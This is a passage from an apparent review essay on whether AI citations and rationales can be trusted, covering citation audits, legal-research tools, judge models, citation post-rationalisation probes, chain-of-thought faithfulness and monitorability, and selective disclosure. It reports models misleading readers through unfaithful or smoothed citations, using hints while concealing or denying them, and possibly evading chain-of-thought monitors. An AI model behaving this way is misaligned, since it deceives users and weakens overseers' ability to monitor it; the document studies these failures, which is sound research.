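Other audits report quite different numbers. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across search assistants and research agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes one benchmark on which OpenAI's Deep Research scored 78% and Claude with search 94%, and another on which the best system reached 65% for citation quality. Some of the spread comes from differences in the systems and questions, but some must come from the scoring rules. Onweller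 and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and they fail a citation whenever the judge is uncertain. A model can therefore lose a point for a general remark at the start of a paragraph when it cites a source only for the next sentence. It would be a mistake to quote any of these percentages as the general accuracy of AI citations.

All of these audits check one citation at a time, so they miss a fault that appears only in conclusions. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call it *smoothing*, meaning that some of the cited evidence supports the conclusion, but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. In one of their examples, a report concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than a rival built on Stable Diffusion. It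 cited a paper on a model called Emu3, which beat a Stable Diffusion model when people compared the pictures, but a table in the same paper shows Emu3 scoring lower on an automatic test.

To measure smoothing, the researchers extracted the main conclusions from each report and had two model-driven agents search all the documents it cited, one for evidence supporting each conclusion and the other for evidence limiting or contradicting it. A judge model then graded the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers regard a grade of 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 25–27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol, 45–54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research reached that level. These are recent systems, so better models haven't eliminated the problem. Smoothing may occur partly because agents don't read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example,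 opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Because models did the scoring at every stage, the large gaps between systems are probably more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers need a stricter standard, and companies have promised them one. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its assistant, Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that product and two from Thomson Reuters (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI). They wrote or adapted 162 legal questions and copied another 40 word for word from a legal benchmark and a set of bar exam practice questions. They registered all 202 publicly before the test so they couldn't pick questions to suit the result, and ran them between March and May 2024. People with legal training scored the answers by hand. A separate scorer,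 working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original verdict on 85.4% of a sample of 48.

The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, with Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI at the lower end and Westlaw's tool at the upper. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or if a source didn't support the claim it was cited for, and they assessed citations only in answers that were otherwise correct. So the range is not a rate of unsupported citations, though people often repeat it as if it were. Length also affects the rate, because a single error is enough for an answer to count as hallucinated. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

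The individual errors are more informative than the rate. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, in which the state's Supreme Court struck that law down. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. A string matcher could have found almost the same words in the judgment. The advertised promise was true only in that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because to find them a lawyer has to open the source, understand it and compare it with the claim.

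These products have changed since 2024, and there is little newer evidence. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) says that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and that each covers only particular tools and tasks at one point in time. The largest recent comparison is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which put 200 questions to three legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who had written it. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher for the relevance and validity of the sources they cited. All four products scored higher than a group of practising lawyers who worked without generative AI.

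That result can't be compared directly with the 2024 one, though it looks much better, because the studies measured different things. Vals AI graded the quality of sources on a scale, while Magesh and colleagues counted answers with any error. Vals AI also let companies withdraw before publication, and it sells services to at least one of the companies that took part. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters participated. Lawyers and litigants still rely on these tools without checking. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

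### When a model does the checking

Most of the audits above use a model as judge, and it makes mistakes. When Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's entailment model with human raters, its verdicts matched theirs 85.1% of the time on whether a sentence had full support and 77.6% of the time on individual citations. Errors at that rate may roughly cancel out in an average, and the average scores for ordinary ChatGPT answers were close to the human ones. But someone checking a single letter could still get a wrong verdict.

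Developers can make the problem worse by using the judge to choose what readers see, because selecting for high scores also selects answers that the judge has overrated. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. Human raters agreed that this helped. But on one set of questions, the automatic score for the chosen answers was 83.9% and the human score was 79.3%, while the two scores for ordinary answers differed by less than a percentage point.

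Long sources also cause trouble. *ALiiCE* shows that several passages joined together can be too long for an entailment model, so that the software cuts off the evidence or the model misses it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) repeats a criticism from earlier work that support often isn't a matter of yes or no. It also cites a benchmark on which even agents built to check legal citations did worst on wrong page references and misrepresented content, the second of which is what a support check is meant to find.

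A judge may also see the model's rationale alongside the evidence. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested how much that rationale sways the verdict. For each of 400 questions whose answers require combining several facts, they kept the evidence and the proposed answer fixed and changed only the rationale. The judge, a DeepSeek model, saw no rationale, the original, a harmless paraphrase, or one of two corrupted versions. One corruption replaced a key name, date or place with a wrong one, and the other altered the reasoning so that it pointed to a different answer. In the council's case, the first might change "12 months" to "6 months" in the rationale while leaving the rules and the decision the same.

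The original rationale barely improved the judge's accuracy. On the largest set of questions, accuracy was 52.0% with it and 51.5% without. Paraphrasing the rationale changed the verdict on support in 1–4% of cases, but corrupting it changed the verdict in 34–55%. When Zhang and Wu removed the instruction to check the rationale and asked only whether the evidence supported the answer, corrupting the rationale still changed 10–22% of verdicts, even though the evidence was the same.

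They then examined 48 corrupted rationales by hand and found that 42 were valid corruptions. In 16 of the 42, the judge still marked the output as supported. In 13 others, the answer was correct but the judge marked it unsupported because of the bad rationale. In the remaining 13, the corruption had also affected the answer or rejection was appropriate. In a separate audit, a person who couldn't see the judge's verdicts rejected or doubted nine of ten corrupted outputs that the judge had accepted.

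The 16 are clear failures. Whether the 13 are failures depends on the purpose of the check. If the council only wants to know whether a decision is right, rejecting a right one is an error, but if it is about to send the explanation to an applicant, it should want the judge to object. The figure of 16 out of 42 doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice, because the researchers planted the errors and balanced the sample by type. But errors of the same general kind do occur naturally, and Zhang and Wu found them in 11 of 100 unaltered rationales.

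Asking the judge for separate verdicts on the answer, the rationale and the output as a whole helped in a test on 100 of the questions. When the rationale contained a wrong name or date, the judge still found the answer supported in 90% of cases but accepted the rationale in only 12%. It also rejected 54 of 66 bad rationales that it had missed when it could give only one verdict. Using a different model as the judge had less predictable effects. Corrupting the rationale changed 28% of verdicts from a small Claude model and about 75% from a Qwen model. It changed only 2–8% from a DeepSeek model built for longer reasoning, probably because that model worked from the evidence and ignored the rationale. Such a judge is hard to mislead, but it also won't flag a wrong explanation.

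### Whether readers check

Human checking avoids some of these errors, but Magesh and colleagues, who had to paste every question into the products and read the cited cases, describe the work as expensive and time-consuming. Vals AI gave its evaluators reference answers with the expected sources, so they didn't have to research the law themselves. Ordinary readers don't have those answers. A short extract is quick to verify but may leave out the context that would make it convincing. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measure this trade-off separately from support in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*.

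Most readers never open the source. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records to study AI Overviews, which Google places above some search results. Only 1% of visits to pages with an Overview led to a click on a source it cited, though many of those searches were presumably trivial. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of conversational assistants, users paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

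Citations can raise trust even when nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five, and some of the citations were random. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but trusted them less when they checked the citations.

Better design can draw attention to doubtful quotations. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 26 creative professionals edit scripts for 20 minutes with each of two versions of an AI assistant. Both versions included quotations and links to their sources. One also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red to show how closely it matched the source, and let users click through to the exact place. With this version, participants hovered over citations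 an average of 21.4 times, compared with 3.5 with the other, and hovered over weak matches more than strong ones. Seventeen people opened at least one source, compared with 11. Participants viewed sources only slightly more often, an average of 2.6 times compared with 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Several said they had run out of time to check further.

Trust also rose, from 4.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Some of that trust was justified, because 79 of the 84 quotations that the software marked yellow or red were wrong. But a green underline meant only that the quoted words were in the source. For example, the software would have underlined paragraph 4 in green in the council's refusal letter.

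## Whether the stated reason produced the answer

A rationale is faithful if the stated reason affected the answer. Comparing the rationale with its source cannot establish this, because it is a claim about cause. The usual test is to change the stated reason, hold everything else fixed, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

To find out whether the assistant got the 12-month rule from paragraph 4, the council could leave the woman's application unchanged and edit the paragraph to require only 6 months. Changing her length of residence wouldn't show this. If the assistant approves the grant under the edited rule, the text of paragraph 4 affected the decision. If it refuses her again while quoting "at least 6 months", the refusal probably came from somewhere else, such as a 12-month rule in its training data.

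Reading the letter can't replace such a test, because a faithful citation and a post-rationalised one can look identical, as in Wallat and colleagues' Berlin example. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers have to look inside the model, because inputs and outputs alone don't reveal whether a citation is faithful. Most experiments observe only inputs and outputs, so they can expose particular failures but can't show whether citations are faithful in general.

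Sometimes a system's design is enough to tell whether the stated reason produced the answer. Wallat and colleagues describe systems that write an answer first and then run a separate search for documents to cite. Those citations can't be faithful, because the systems didn't use the documents to write the answer. GopherCite had its documents from the start, so its citations could be faithful.

### Removing the cited source

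*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) turns the test into a score. For a claim c and a document d,

score(d, c) = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed).

Suppose the assistant refuses the woman's application in 95 of 100 runs when it has paragraph 4, and in 30 of 100 when it doesn't. The score is 0.65, so paragraph 4 had a large effect. A score near 0 would mean removing the paragraph made almost no difference.

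The score depends on how the tester removes the text. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) audit a chain of thought by replacing the passages that each step cites with the word "redacted". They leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the labels and layout, and ask a model to judge the step again. The placeholder signals that evidence is missing, and the judging model usually becomes more inclined to say it is unsure. Part of any fall in its confidence may therefore be a reaction to the placeholder. Karim and colleagues suggest trying several methods, such as deleting the passage or masking it with text of the same length, and accepting a result only if it holds for all of them.

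Removal tests have a more serious weakness when two sources say the same thing. Suppose a guidance note repeats the council's 12-month rule, and the council tests all four combinations:

| Text given to the assistant | Runs that refuse the grant |
|---|---|
| Paragraph 4 and the guidance note | 95% |
| Guidance note only | 94% |
| Paragraph 4 only | 94% |
| Neither | 30% |

Removing paragraph 4 alone gives a score of 0.01, as does removing the note alone, but removing both gives 0.65. Someone who ran only the first two tests would wrongly conclude that neither text mattered. The refusals depended on the rule, but the scores can't show which copy the assistant used when both were present. A letter that cites paragraph 4 might therefore be faithful and still fail a test that removes only that paragraph.

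If someone alters the relevant part of a cited document, Wallat and colleagues expect a faithful model either to change its statement or to reach the same statement from different evidence or its memory. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the citation was unfaithful.

The number of runs needed to test every combination of sources grows quickly. With n passages there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 32 for five passages and more than a million for twenty, and each needs many runs because a model's output varies. The tester also can't remove what the model learned in training, which may explain the 30% of refusals that remain when both texts are gone. Altering one copy of the rule and leaving the other takes fewer runs, but it creates a contradiction that the real documents don't contain, which may change how the assistant behaves.

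### Planting words in another passage

Another approach is to leave the cited source in place and add something irrelevant elsewhere. If the answer stays the same, the citation should too. Wallat and colleagues tried this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite documents. They took short statements from the model's answers, typically two to four tokens long, and added them to other documents. They asked the same questions again and looked at the cases where the new answer repeated the statement. In these cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was chosen at random, and 57% of the time if the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it.

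The 57% figure is only the rate at which one model cited documents that the researchers had tampered with. But Wallat and colleagues summarise it as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised, and *The Deterministic Horizon* applies it to current systems in general.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. Its probe has three steps.

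1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. Software takes four consecutive words from one of those sentences, choosing the four with the most characters, and adds them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence.
3. The model answers again with the same instructions. Software finds the new sentence that best matches the original and checks whether it now cites the doctored passage.

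In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the five passages.

A citation could also move for some other reason, so the researchers subtract the rate at which the model cites the passage without the planted words:

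Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control).

In the main version of the probe, the control rate is zero by design. Taking out the four words restores the original passages exactly, and the model always picks its most probable token, so it writes its original answer again. That answer did not cite the passage for that sentence, because the software chose the passage on that basis. The rates for the four sets of questions were therefore:

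| Questions | Citations that moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put this at roughly one citation in seven for the first three sets, whose questions are based on Wikipedia, though the rate for QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. They can't say why the rate is so much lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and produces longer answers.

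The control made a large difference in another version, where the software planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. On RAGTruth, the model cited the doctored passage somewhere in its new answer 90% of the time, but the control rate was 100% because the software had selected only passages that the model was already citing. Wallat and colleagues found a rate of 55% for passages of this kind but ran no control, so their figure is hard to interpret.

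Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to answer correctly teaches it to cite faithfully. They used three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which had been trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None showed a detectable improvement. On Natural Questions, for example, their rates of unfaithful citation were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, against 14.0% for the original model. Only one of the twelve comparisons was statistically significant, and in that one R-Search did worse than the original model on RAGTruth, at 5.9% against 2.9%. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points, so it may have missed a small improvement. The result is still plausible, because the rewards depended on the answer (and, for R-Search, partly on the search steps), so citing the wrong passage did not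 reduce them.

These results come from models with 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The researchers also gave every model five fixed passages, but developers had trained the agents to run their own searches. This mismatch may be why Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions.

The probe measures sensitivity to surface wording, which is only loosely related to whether the model used a source. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the doctored passage does contain the words of the claim. A model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages, and they did not check by hand how often that explanation fits. A citation that moves also doesn't prove that the original one was unfaithful, because the model may well have used the article about Ledger the first time. A citation that doesn't move could still be unfaithful, because a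 model could answer from memory and then choose a supporting passage by its meaning, in which case four stray words wouldn't affect it. The 14% is therefore not an estimate of the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, which could be higher or lower.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising agents during training whenever a citation follows the planted words. An agent trained this way would probably learn to ignore such words, but it might not rely on its sources any more than before.

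### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

Many recent models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and researchers often treat it as an account of how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 papers from the previous year that used chains of thought, 244 presented them as a way to interpret the model.

Researchers can test whether a stated reason produced the answer by planting a cause they control and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. Even the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness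 is overstated* accepts the logic of this experiment. The cases differ only in the misleading feature, so if it changes the answer but never appears in the reasoning, it must have influenced the answer at least partly in a way the text doesn't show.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in 2025. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and, according to Young, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed chain is not evidence of faithfulness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that reasoning models have sometimes denied that a question contained a hint while using it.

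Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose developers publish the parameters, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Each model answered every question without a hint, and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as influential. This happened 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, giving

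faithfulness rate = influential hints acknowledged / all influential hints.

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently score better. The rate depended heavily on the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

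DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge counted more kinds of statement as acknowledgement. Young also scored the replies with a second method, which accepted any reply containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models. For hints that attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, this method put the acknowledgement rate at 97.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 put it at 53.9%. Much of the gap arises because the keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Young had no human verdicts to check which method was more accurate. The number of hints that influenced an answer is also uncertain, because adding an irrelevant sentence to the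 question might have caused some of the same changes of answer.

A person who sees only the final answer is much less likely to see the hint mentioned. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the influential hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, though a short answer also leaves out most of the other working. Either way, the council's applicant sees only a final answer, her letter. If the assistant's working mentioned her postcode, she wouldn't know unless the council kept the working and showed it to her.

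Some researchers object to treating every unmentioned hint as a failure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. No readable text could list every influence on an answer. The results may also depend on the use of misleading hints. Young cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A high acknowledgement rate in one of these experiments may therefore not carry over to useful information, such as a rule the model applied correctly.

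### When the answer depends on the written reasoning

A chain of thought is more likely to be informative if the model can't do the task without it. Researchers can measure how much the answer y depends on the chain t by replacing t with an altered version t′ and comparing p(y | x, t) with p(y | x, t′), where x is the prompt. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this with Claude models by cutting chains short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing steps. The effect on the answer varied widely from task to task.

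This measure reflects the model's ability as much as its reasoning text, because a model that can answer a question unaided will depend less on its chain of thought. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which tests whether Lanham and colleagues' results hold for other models, refers to this problem. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on "reasoning theater" that, like Cox and colleagues' work on small models, found models that settle on an answer early but keep generating steps.

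METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that the hint experiments mostly tested tasks of this easy kind. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in its chain of thought. In August 2025, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* reported tests with 131 clues, many of them much harder to use. One was a programmer's note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B these clues with mathematics problems that the models could not solve alone. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, which made lucky guesses unlikely.

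METR found only three plausibly unfaithful chains of thought in the 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning, and even those may have been labelling errors. But it used a relaxed definition, which counts a chain as faithful if it mentions the clue or shows all the major steps. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7, the chain counts as faithful because it shows all the arithmetic, even though the model invented the dream. When METR required the chain to acknowledge the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even on complex clues. The stricter definition is usually the relevant one for someone reading a rationale, because a council letter with the right calculation and an invented source would still mislead the applicant.

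METR instead wanted to know whether an investigator could detect what a model was doing, and the visible steps may be enough for that. A second model read the problems and the chains of thought without seeing the clues. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those without one. Researchers use *monitorability* to mean how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour. A chain of thought can be monitorable without being faithful. METR had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and that prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often.

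Emmons and colleagues (2025) drew a general conclusion from similar results: chains of thought fail as evidence when the model doesn't need them, and become monitorable when it does. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that this is too simple. One of their tasks was to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They kept only cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without a chain of thought, so it could not have settled on the diagnosis in advance. They then removed one fact from the case, generated at least a thousand new chains, and compared the results. If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the share without it, then

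R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of correct answers that the fact can have influenced. If a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, R is 20%.

For Qwen3-8B, R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field called "query on thyroxine". The chains of thought almost never described either as affecting the diagnosis. The true shares may be higher, because a fact can also influence answers that would have been right without it.

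R describes a large set of answers and can't show which of them the fact influenced. Suppose the council finds that the applicant's postcode influenced at least 20% of refusals, and that none of the letters mention it. The council would know that some letters were unfaithful, but it couldn't tell the woman whether hers was one of them.

Bürger and colleagues' results are compatible with METR's because the tasks differed. A model could only use METR's complex clues by working through them, and those steps appeared in the text. A patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without needing a step of its own. To find where that influence occurred, Bürger and colleagues kept a chain written without the fact and inserted the fact only at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This produced 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore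 have come earlier, by changing what the model wrote in the chain without appearing there as a reason. They expect monitoring to work once a factor requires enough consecutive steps of its own, but they haven't tested that. They studied harmless tasks, using models with up to 31 billion parameters. The score they built on R also has a flaw, since a model could get full marks by declaring that every fact was influential.

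Even correct written working may not determine a model's answer. Karim and colleagues describe a model that counts the r's in "strawberry" letter by letter, keeps an accurate running total, and then gives the wrong number. In related tests, they gave small models several labelled values and asked for one. When Qwen2.5-3B named the wrong value, they could still read the right one from its internal activity 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance, so the model often had the right value available but didn't use it.

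*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits a chain of thought into statements and uses software to trace each one back through earlier statements to the question. This can find a medical recommendation that neither the question nor the earlier statements support. But the method checks only the structure of the text, so a well-ordered chain will pass even if it had no effect on the answer.

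### What developers say about current models

OpenAI reports that the chains of thought of its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, are harder to monitor than those of earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the document that accompanied Astra in September 2026, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra also scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

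OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. It found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and suggests the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit METR's argument, because a monitor has little to read when a model can do the task in few written steps.

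OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and they concern misbehaviour rather than the reasons customers receive. Still, OpenAI has little to gain by reporting a decline. Several of its researchers had also warned of the problem by co-writing a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

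Training can weaken the link between a chain of thought and an answer. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists some causes that other researchers have raised. Developers may penalise a model for what a monitor finds in its chain, which teaches it to write chains that look harmless. They may accidentally let the chain affect the score for the answer, or build models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The paper adds another cause, which is rewards that don't accurately describe what the developer wants.

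A test of one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, or even about the same model after more training. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. The conditions form a chain, so the earliest one to fail would show where monitoring first broke down. The proposal specifies what developers should disclose but not how they should measure it, so that they can adopt better tests as researchers develop them.

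## Selective disclosure: accurate quotations that leave out what matters

Making the council's assistant more faithful wouldn't fix its refusal letter. If the assistant relied only on paragraph 4 and accurately reported that, the letter would still leave out paragraph 6.

### A definition and some hard cases

Let E be the full body of evidence on a question, and S the part that a rationale shows. Write J(E) for the conclusion a careful judge would reach from all the evidence, and J(S) for the conclusion the same judge reaches from the rationale. As a working definition, a rationale discloses selectively if

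every item in S is true, and J(S) ≠ J(E).

A lie fails the first condition because it puts something false into S. An honest summary fails the second because the judge reaches the same conclusion, even if the summary drops nine-tenths of the evidence. Relevance filtering is harder to distinguish from selective disclosure, because a filter meant to remove only material that makes no difference can remove material that does. A search for rules about length of residence might return paragraph 4 and miss paragraph 6, which never mentions months. One way to check whether a filter is slanted is to request the best passages twice, once for a letter granting the money and once for a letter refusing it. A neutral filter returns the same passages both times. But this test detects only slanted selection, and a neutral filter that misses paragraph 6 harms the applicant just as much.

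Research on deception usually considers intent, which this definition does not. The scoring guide in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of language models, excludes ordinary mistakes unless there is evidence of deliberate misleading. It also excludes "benign omission", such as shortening an answer, dropping irrelevant details, protecting private information or openly declining to disclose something. Most of these exclusions also fit the definition above. For example, openly declining to disclose something fits because a reader who knows that the council has withheld a document can at least ask for it.

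Suppose the rules also had a paragraph 7, limiting paragraph 6 to people who moved before 2020. The applicant moved seven months ago, so the refusal would be correct. A letter that omitted both paragraphs would lead her to the right conclusion, but adding only paragraph 6 would mislead her. We therefore have to compare the conclusion she draws from the letter with the one she would draw from the full evidence. Asking whether one omitted item would have changed her mind isn't enough.

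A one-sided rationale can also support the right answer. If most of the evidence favours "yes" and the rationale quotes only that side, the judge gets the answer right but is too confident in it. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs the answer, but it does matter to an applicant deciding whether an appeal is worth the trouble, because she needs to know how strong the case is. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to specify which judgement the reader needs to make.

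They also have to specify E. If the council's software never gave paragraph 6 to the assistant, the letter was complete relative to what the assistant had but badly incomplete relative to the rules. Comparing the letter with what the assistant had helps an engineer find the fault, but the applicant needs it compared with the rules.

Finally, J depends on who is reading, because how much an omission misleads depends partly on what the reader infers from what is left unsaid. A welfare adviser who knows the scheme by heart would think of paragraph 6 immediately on reading the same letter. Even a reader who doesn't know the rules might wonder what the letter had left out.

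### How many accurate rationales one file allows

Take a file with 20 relevant sentences of equal weight, of which 14 favour "yes" and 6 favour "no". A rationale has room for three quotations. There are 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 ways to choose three sentences from the file:

| Sentences quoted | Number of ways | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|
| Three for "yes" | 364 | 31.9% |
| Two for "yes", one for "no" | 546 | 47.9% |
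| One for "yes", two for "no" | 210 | 18.4% |
| Three for "no" | 20 | 1.75% |

So someone who wants to argue for "no" can choose among 20 rationales, each wholly accurate and unanimous. Random choice would produce one of them about once in 57 attempts. Software that matches quotations to their source would approve all 20.

The table also shows that three quotations make a poor summary even when nobody slants the selection. In about 20% of random selections, at least two of the three quotations favour "no", although the file favours "yes" by more than two to one.

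Asking for more quotations helps only when the number required exceeds the number of sentences favouring one answer. Any seven quotations from this file must include at least one that favours "yes". But real files are often much longer. If 60 of 200 sentences favour "no", the proportion is the same, but there are 34,220 possible three-quotation rationales made up entirely of sentences favouring "no", and even a rationale with 60 quotations could leave out every sentence favouring "yes".

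The effect of quotations on a reader depends on how the reader thinks they were chosen. Suppose a reader knows that a file's 20 sentences split 14 to 6, but thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the majority. The rationale quotes three sentences for "no". If they were chosen at random, all three would be for "no" in 364 of 1,140 possible selections if the file favoured "no", but in only 20 of 1,140 if it favoured "yes". That makes the odds about 18 to 1, so the reader should be about 95% sure that the file favours "no". If the reader instead knows that the writer would have found three sentences for "no" whichever way the file leaned, the quotations are no evidence of which side has the majority, and the reader should stay at 50%.

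Counting sentences simplifies the arithmetic, but sentences are rarely equally important as evidence. In the council's rules, a single sentence decides the case, so leaving out that sentence is enough to mislead the reader.

### Why a sceptical judge can force full disclosure

Economists have studied the same problem in markets where a seller can't lie about a product but can withhold information. Their central result is hopeful, because rational buyers can infer what the seller leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or make any true statement, such as "there are at least six apples in the box". A rational buyer takes this to mean exactly six, because a seller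 with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer takes silence to mean that the box is empty.

In a numerical example, a discloser holds evidence with a value x that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The discloser wants the judge's estimate of x to be as high as possible, and can either show the evidence or stay silent. The judge knows that the evidence exists.

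1. If everyone stays silent, the judge's best estimate is the average, 50.
2. Anyone with a value above 50 now does better by showing the evidence.
3. The silent ones therefore have values from 0 to 50, and the judge lowers the estimate for silence to 25.
4. Anyone above 25 now shows the evidence, the estimate falls to 12.5, and so on down.

Economists call this *unravelling*. It stops only when the judge's estimate of a silent discloser's value reaches zero. Let s be that estimate. Only people with values up to s stay silent, and their average is s/2. A rational judge's estimate must equal that average, so s = s/2, which is true only when s = 0. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, prove the same result for any continuous distribution of values between two limits. For any s above the minimum, the average of the values up to s is below s, so no estimate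 above the minimum can last.

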